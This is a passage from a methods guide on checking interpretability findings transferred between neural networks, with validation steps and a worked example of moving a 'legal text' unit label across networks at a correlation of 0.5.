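1. Fit the correspondence on one set of inputs and test it on another that includes the concept of interest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a strict version, which fits a rotation on some concepts and tests steering on others that share no word stems with them.
2. Find the target network's own direction for a few concepts and use it as a ceiling. Otherwise a poor result could mean either that the transfer failed or that the target barely represents the concept.
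3. Compare with a random direction of equal side effect, and with a map fitted on wrongly paired examples. Sadeghi and Becker's steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of one group of wrong answers in their three models, which looks like a small success until one sees that random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.
4. Intervene in the target. Remove the unit or feature, or steer with the direction, and check that the behaviour changes as it did in the source. For a circuit, do this for each connection.
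5. Report each finding separately. An average over languages would have hidden the ones for which steering failed.

### Moving a label when the correlation is 0.5

Suppose a researcher has labelled a unit in network A "legal text", and 90% of the tokens that activate it come from legal documents. Its best match in network B has a correlation of 0.5 with it. This is slightly higher than the correlation of a typical pair in Jordan and colleagues' averaged networks, but the unit would fail Gurnee and colleagues' test for universal units.

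To see what 0.5 means for the label, treat both units as either on or off, each on for a share p = 0.01 of tokens. They are on together for a share

p² + 0.5 · p(1 − p) = 0.00505.

In 100,000 tokens, each unit is on 1,000 times, and they are on together 505 times. Two unrelated units would overlap about ten times, so chance doesn't explain the match. If the label is as accurate on the shared tokens as on the other tokens that activate A's unit, about 455 of the shared tokens are legal text. The correlation doesn't show how many of the other 495 tokens that activate B's unit are legal text, so the label's accuracy in B could be anywhere from 46%, if none are, to 95%, if all are. In the second case, B's unit may detect kinds of legal text that A's unit misses.

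The researcher should therefore look at tokens that activate B's unit but not A's. If 20 of 100 such tokens are legal text, the label is right for about 455 + 99 = 554 of the 1,000 tokens, or 55%, which is too low to keep it unchanged. If most of the other 80 come from financial reports, "formal documents" might be a better label, but the researcher should test it on new text because it was chosen after seeing these examples.

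If a label passes, the next step is to switch off B's unit and measure the loss on legal text. The loss should rise more on legal text than on other text, and more than it does after switching off another unit that is active equally often and has equally large weights. If it doesn't, the label describes when the unit responds but not what it contributes to the network.

The researcher should also not pass the label from B to a third network. If A's unit has a correlation of 0.5 with B's unit, and B's unit has a correlation of 0.5 with a unit in the third network, the correlation between the first and third units can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The researcher should instead match A's unit directly to a unit in the third network and repeat the same tests.
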